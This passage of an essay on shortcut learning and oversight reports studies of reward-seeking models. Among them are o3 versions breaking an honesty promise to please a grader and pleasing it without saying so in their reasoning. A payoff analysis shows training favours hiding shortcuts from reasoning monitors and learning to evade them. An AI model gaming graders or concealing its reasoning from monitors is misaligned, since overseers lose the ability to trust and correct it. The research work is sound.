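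In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims. In one set, the grader (the automatic process that scores the model's work) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

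They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

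The later version followed the grader much more closely, even against its developers' stated wishes. It had already broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any of the documents. So the documents that favoured finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour, and it may already have been acting as if finishing would be rewarded.

A similar trend appeared with harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use double quotes. Across fourteen coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader on average, though the size of the trend varied. When the documents set two parties against each other and neither was a grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it unlikely that later versions simply believed whatever they read.

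Training a model to hack its rewards made it shift further towards the grader's preference. The researchers examined a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that others had trained this way. Its average shift was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

A model may therefore treat a labeller's standards as facts about the labeller. Such a model will write assertively if the grader likes assertive prose, and avoid the word "stamp" if the grader objects to it. If the grader changes the stamps and checks the diagnosis, the model has to read the lungs, at least when it expects such a check. So it could recognise a test with the artifact removed, pass it, and then go back to using the stamp. Højmark and colleagues put their claims in training documents partly because a capable model may recognise a grader's preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one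 of their hand-picked examples, a model said it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

The reasoning often revealed the motive, but not reliably. In the researchers' targeted tests, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of cases and acted to please it in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of cases, the model acted to please the grader without writing about it.

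The comparison with a student holds less well after the examination, because the second student will eventually have patients and may want to treat them well. Højmark and colleagues point out that when there is no grader, nothing ties a reward-seeking model's behaviour to what its developers intended. These results come from a model that OpenAI had given no safety training, so they show what reinforcement learning for capability can do, and released models may behave better.

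### Which effect to expect

Copying is least likely when labellers can check a step without relying on their impression of it. An assertive tone won't improve the rating from a labeller who works through a multiplication step. Wen and colleagues' raters had only a few minutes to judge a whole program, so they had to go by how it looked. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a task into steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. In radiology, an overseer can verify that a step describes the lungs correctly, but not that the description led to the diagnosis.

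If labellers knowingly use a shortcut, they will approve of reasoning that cites it, as GeoGuessr players would with the camera blur. The model then learns the shortcut, and training doesn't reward hiding it. Shortcuts that labellers use unknowingly are a bigger problem. Radiologists who rely on the stamp without realising it would still reject any written step that cites it, so a model rewarded for both matching their diagnoses and writing reasoning they approve of does best by using the stamp without mentioning it. Supervision by honest and competent people could therefore train a model to hide its shortcuts.

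The effect of a penalty also depends on whether it falls on taking a shortcut or on mentioning it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives of an agent that is rewarded for completing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Training can favour breaking the rule whenever this earns more on average, after penalties, than keeping it. Suppose a model earns 1 for a solution that uses a shortcut and 0.6 on average for an honest attempt, and loses 2 whenever the monitor catches the shortcut. If the monitor catches it with probability *p*, the shortcut earns 1 − 2*p* on average, which is more than 0.6 when *p* is below 0.2.

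| What the monitor examines | Honest attempt | Shortcut, mentioned | Shortcut, unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning (catches 90% of mentioned shortcuts and 5% of unmentioned ones) | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| The solution (catches half of all shortcuts) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| The solution (catches 10% of all shortcuts) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When a monitor reads the model's reasoning, the model earns the most reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, so training favours hiding it. If the monitor checks the solution instead, it only has to be fairly good to make solving the task honestly the best choice. A poor monitor of the solution doesn't stop the shortcut, but it gives the model no reason to hide it, so developers can at least read about it in the reasoning trace.

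Apollo Research, a safety lab, has published excerpts of model reasoning that include a small example of a penalty on the act. The model was told not to use code for its calculations. It considered whether anyone would know, concluded that "they will see I executed code", and decided to comply. The prospect of detection prevented the shortcut here, but the model might well have taken it if it had thought nobody could look.

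Baum argues that these probabilities don't stay fixed, because further training can make a model better at evading the monitor and therefore less safe. In the example above, a monitor that initially catches half of all shortcuts stops working once the model has learned to evade it more than 80% of the time. Baum also argues that training can favour motivated reasoning, even if nobody scores the reasoning, because a model that has produced a justification for an action is more likely to take it. Better monitors help, in Baum's view, but lead to a contest in which a single failure could be disastrous once models are capable enough.

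Developers who want to know which effect they have produced therefore need at least one check that they have not used in training. For the X-ray model, they could swap the stamps on a set of scans and check whether the diagnoses change, never using the result as a reward.

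## Who decides which cues are intended

Swapping the stamps on X-rays tests a model only because someone has already decided that a diagnosis shouldn't depend on the stamps. Under the validity standard, a model should rely on the intended signal, and people decide which signal is intended. A critic can therefore object that human judgment is still the target, and that developers might as well have asked for approval.

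Research on shortcuts gives the critic some support. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers to see why researchers called a correlation spurious. In 44 percent of the papers, the reason was that it would fail on new data, in 36 percent that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28 percent that it was harmful, and in 18 percent that a person wouldn't use it, with some papers giving several reasons. Only 4 percent used the usual definition in statistics, which calls a correlation spurious if it isn't causal. Even that definition wouldn't settle the matter, because a correlation that isn't causal can still be useful. The tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one can help to predict the other though neither causes the other. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness seems to be "in the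 eye of the beholder".

This goes a little too far. People choose the task, but whether a cue helps with it is often a question of fact, which they can get wrong.

### Five cues and three purposes

Suppose three people want to use a street photograph that contains five cues. One is a GeoGuessr player, one is a journalist who has to find out where a stranger took a phone picture, and one is a geography teacher.

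| Cue | Winning the game | Locating a journalist's photograph | Teaching geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera generation | Fair evidence | No use, since Google's camera didn't take the picture | No use |
| Road markings | Fair evidence | Fair evidence, unless someone has repainted the road | Depends on the syllabus |
| Vegetation | Fair evidence | Fair evidence, if the journalist allows for the season | Central to a lesson on climate |
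| Language on signs | Fair evidence | Fair evidence, though a foreign restaurant can mislead | Central to a lesson on languages, a shortcut in one on climate |
| Sun position | Fair evidence of the hemisphere, with the game's compass | Fair evidence, if the journalist can work out which way the camera faced | Central to a lesson on the seasons |

Evidence can settle nearly every entry for the player and the journalist, because both want the right place and a cue is good if it leads there in the pictures they will actually see. Someone who insisted that camera generation helps with phone pictures would be mistaken. A fair cue can still be weak. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes how the model Grok mistook a flood in Spain for one in Venice, based on clues that pointed only to Europe.

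The teacher wants pupils to do more than name the right place. A pupil who recognises Thai script will name Thailand correctly every time but may learn nothing about the monsoon. Accuracy tests can't show that this is a shortcut, because the cue never fails. The teacher has to say what the lesson is for, and another teacher might reasonably disagree. So the critic is right about some tasks, and developers need a way to find out what people want from those tasks.

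### Learning what experts want by watching them

Developers might hope to avoid asking which cues are intended by using *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that infer a reward function (a numerical description of what someone wants) from what that person does. These methods can work well at large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

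The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained the limits of this approach in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). Even with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations, we wouldn't know how to derive a reasonable account of what the person wants. A machine can match an expert by copying the table, but to do better it must know which entries are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair". Making the model of the person more accurate doesn't help, because it then copies the mistakes more exactly.

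The error models of the time mostly treated mistakes as random noise. But a GeoGuessr player who relies on the camera blur does so round after round, so a method that models only random mistakes will count following the blur as part of what the player wants. Christiano accepts that simple error models can be good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would be for designing a city or running a company.

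Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a stronger result. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the person's wants into behaviour and contains all their biases. An observer sees only the behaviour π, where

*p*(*R*) = π.

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any account of what a person wants.

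The emergency doctors who tested too many patients with chest pain show why this matters. Suppose a doctor's decisions follow a simple rule, which is to order a test whenever

*r* + *c* > 2,

where *r* is the patient's true risk in percent, with the chest pain already taken into account, and *c* is 1 for patients with chest pain and 0 for everyone else. There are at least two ways to read this.

| | The doctor overrates chest pain | The doctor values reassurance |
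|---|---|---|
| What the doctor wants | To test patients whose risk is above 2 percent | To find blockages, and also to reassure patients in pain |
| What *c* represents | A mistaken extra point of risk | The value of reassurance |
| What the doctor does for a patient with chest pain and a risk of 1.5 percent | Tests | Tests |
| What a model that serves the doctor's aims should do for this patient | Not test | Test |

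Both readings predict the same behaviour for every patient the doctor will ever see, so a longer record won't show which is right. We could watch the doctor in a setting where patients never learn their results, so a test can't reassure them. If the doctor kept testing as before, that would be evidence against the reading that the tests are meant to reassure patients. But the doctor might be testing for their own peace of mind or from habit, and either explanation would fit the new behaviour too. Without some assumption about how rational the doctor is, we can always find another explanation that fits what we observe.

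Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy for scientific problems of this form, doesn't work here. One very simple account gives a reward of 1 to whatever the doctor does and 0 to everything else. It needs hardly any information beyond the behaviour itself, and it treats every shortcut as intended. Another account reverses both parts of the true one, so that the doctor wants to miss blockages and worry patients but always chooses what serves these aims worst. It is about as simple as the true account. A realistic account, by contrast, has to describe human biases in detail. It would have to include, for example, that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods in one experiment, and that the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

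The last part of the argument is less secure than the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, which depends on the programming language, and they only conjecture that the realistic account is complex. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. Developers can't get such assumptions from observation, so they have to supply them.

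*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows that if two possibilities produce the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A procedure that recommended testing our patient 70 percent of the time would be right 70 percent of the time if the doctor values reassurance, but only 30 percent if the doctor overrates chest pain. One of the paper's remedies is to get a reliable statement from the person, which here means asking the doctor.

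### Models that say what people would believe

A capable model may know more than the doctor about which cues are sound, so developers might also ask the model. Training it to answer honestly is difficult. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system protects a diamond in the vault by choosing actions too complicated for people to follow, and it predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it. To predict the camera's picture correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers therefore train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

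They train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two kinds of reporter would do well on these. A *direct translator* puts what the system knows into human terms. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person who watched the video would believe. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the translator says it is gone and the simulator says it is still there.

If the training labels contain mistakes, training that rewards agreement with them will even favour the simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong. A translator that knows the truth matches 980 labels, while a perfect simulator matches all 1,000.

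The same thing could happen if developers asked a diagnostic model which of its cues would work at other hospitals. Radiologists could confidently label the lungs as a cue that would work and the stamp as one that wouldn't. If developers then asked about an unfamiliar texture in the tissue, a human simulator would give the answer radiologists would give, even if the model had good evidence against it.

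One remedy that Christiano and colleagues consider is for a trusted person to tamper with the vault in ways that fool other people, and then label what really happened. Developers could similarly make secret changes to scans that a radiologist can't see, and label those. This defeats a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that reasons as well as possible with human concepts, because the person who planned the tampering used those concepts too. Another proposal, in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, but a reporter could satisfy this by choosing at random among the stories that fit the video.

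These worst-case arguments show that a method could fail, not that it usually will, and some experiments are more encouraging. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes work by Mallen and Belrose, who trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations could still recover the right answer in those cases, even though it had learned only from prompts without "Bob". But the researchers could check the classifier because they knew the right answers. Developers can't do that when no expert knows whether a cue is sound.

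Developers can also try to correct for what the raters believe. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a simulated robot hand that people rated highly because it seemed to grasp a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know what the raters believed, they can attribute the high rating to grasping instead of hovering. In Lang and Forré's theory, how strongly a rater believes each feature is present is multiplied by how much the rater values it, and the rating is the sum of these products. If raters always believe that two features occur together, developers can learn only the combined value from their ratings. A rating of 5 could mean that the features are worth 5 and 0, or 2 and 3. Developers can tell these apart only if the raters' beliefs vary enough to separate the features. The method therefore needs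 a good account of what raters believe, which is hard to get when they don't know what influences them.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) describe the evaluator to the model during training, then ask for answers that would suit a better evaluator. In one experiment, a model checked simple sums and earned rewards for agreeing with users even when they were wrong. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the prompt later described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, the model accepted 21.6 percent of false answers, compared with 47.9 percent after ordinary training. Three of the nine training runs failed to produce the improvement. Harris and colleagues also knew exactly what was wrong with their evaluator, whereas a hospital that doesn't suspect the stamp can't describe a radiologist free of its influence.

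### Asking experts which cues they would still endorse

A labeller who plays GeoGuessr may approve the step "the blur points to India" because it is true in the game, but would probably reject it if asked whether they would still use the cue on a picture from a stranger's phone. Endorsement on reflection is therefore a more useful standard than approval, because it separates what experts rely on now from what they think the task calls for. The doctor could likewise say whether a test would still be worthwhile if it reassured nobody.

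Experts can judge whether a cue is intended without knowing which cues influenced them. Developers can run experiments on the model or the experts to find candidate cues, then ask the experts about each one. But the experts do need to know how the material was collected. A player who has seen Kyrgyzstan only in pictures Google took in autumn may think its hills are always brown and endorse that cue. Telling the player when the pictures were taken would help, but developers could do so only if they had noticed the timing themselves.

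The experts' answers also have to be reasonably stable, and Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to doubt that they are. The order of questions can change what people say about their values. In experiments by Slovic and Tversky on a well-known puzzle about risky choices, some participants changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. Reflection is meant to let people change their minds for good reasons, but someone has to decide which arguments the experts hear before their answers count. Developers could present the arguments in different orders to different experts, and treat a cue as disputed if the verdict depends on the order.

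### What examiners do about the same problem

Educational testers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. They use the term *construct* for the ability or trait a test is supposed to measure, and they ask whether the evidence supports reading the scores as a measure of it. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick, a psychologist at the company that produced the SAT, treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test itself, so the same test can support one conclusion and not another.

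Messick describes two ways a test can go wrong. It may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, or too broad, so that scores also depend on something else. In the second case, extraneous clues can make questions too easy for some people, which Messick calls "construct-irrelevant easiness". The SAT students who answered without the passages benefited from it. A test can also be hard for irrelevant reasons, as when a science exam uses such difficult language that poor readers fail it. But if an employer wants to predict success in a job that requires both science and reading, the difficult language is not a flaw.

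The developer of a geolocation model might first write down what a high score should mean, such as that the model can locate phone pictures taken by strangers. The developer would then list other explanations for a high score, such as that the model recognises Google's cameras or remembers the pictures, and look for evidence against each. People still decide what the score should mean, but they do so before seeing the results, and others can challenge their decision. They also don't have to approve every step of the model's reasoning.

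This assumes that people can agree on the construct. Messick admits that deciding what is irrelevant is "tricky and contentious". For example, skill in explaining mathematics might count as irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but it was part of "mathematical power", a broader goal that American mathematics teachers had adopted. Like an artifact-removed test, the procedure also depends on somebody thinking of the right explanations to check.

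### Testing on material that others collected

Developers can test a model on material from a different source to catch some artifacts that nobody has thought of. *Scaling Image Geo-Localization to Continent Level* (2025) describes a model that was trained on Street View images and tested on pictures from walkers' backpacks and ordinary phones. If such a model relied on the height or type of the car's camera, its accuracy should fall on the phone pictures, whether or not the researchers had suspected that reliance.

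The new material must not share the old artifacts, which is hard to ensure. *Pinpoint* (2026) notes that three widely used geolocation collections all come from Flickr, which favours English-speaking and densely populated places. A model could do well on all three having learned only what Flickr's users like to photograph. Two of the collections date from 2017, so later models have probably seen them in training. New material doesn't stay unseen for long either. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, Bellingcat repeated its test after two months and had to leave out five photographs because it had published them with the first results.

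New material may also differ from the original in ways other than the artifact. In *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025), researchers compared Street View images with their own photographs, which had never appeared online. They suggest that their photographs showed a wider view and more context, which could itself affect accuracy. A fairer comparison would use both cameras to photograph the same places from the same angle.

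Even a perfect test of this kind can't show whether people should want a cue to be used. Bell and Wang give the example of software that detects abusive posts. Much online abuse mentions minority groups, so those mentions predict abuse across collections. A detector that relies on them will also flag harmless posts in which people describe themselves. Likewise, if police everywhere respond to appearance, defendants' faces will predict rearrest in every new county. Independent material removes an artifact only if the process that created the artifact was different there.

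### When a model finds a sound cue that no expert knows

Suppose a network detects a texture in mammograms that predicts cancer two years before radiologists can see anything. This is plausible, since there is evidence that early cancer leaves traces in fine detail. Radiologists would have no reason to endorse the texture as a cue, but a refusal would show only that they were unfamiliar with it.

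The examiners' approach gives different results depending on how people define the construct. The texture is irrelevant if the aim is to read mammograms as a good radiologist does, but it belongs in the test if the aim is to find women who will develop cancer, because a test limited to the signs radiologists know would be too narrow. For screening, the second definition is clearly better, because patients care about the cancer and not how it was found.

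Tests at other hospitals can then show whether the texture works, provided that the results are checked against biopsies and later diagnoses. Checking them against radiologists' opinions of the same scans would reintroduce the experts' errors and blind spots. Suppose the texture gives the right result for 88 percent of women at each of five hospitals with different machines, while radiologists are right for 80 percent. Rejecting the texture because no expert recognises it would mean eight fewer correct results for every hundred women.

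Such cases may become more common. Christiano and colleagues argue that training a network to predict something can take far fewer resources than training one that also explains it to people. They imagine a future version of AlphaFold that predicts protein structures well, while a system able to explain them would take far more resources to build. People might then know little about the cues such a model uses, except that they work.

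That knowledge is harder to extend to new conditions. A dermatologist can foresee that surgical ink will mislead a skin cancer classifier at a clinic that marks its patients differently. But nobody could predict whether the texture would remain in images from a new machine that smooths them, because nobody would know what the texture was. A hospital could still use the network, but would have to retest it whenever the equipment changed and keep radiologists reading the scans in the meantime.
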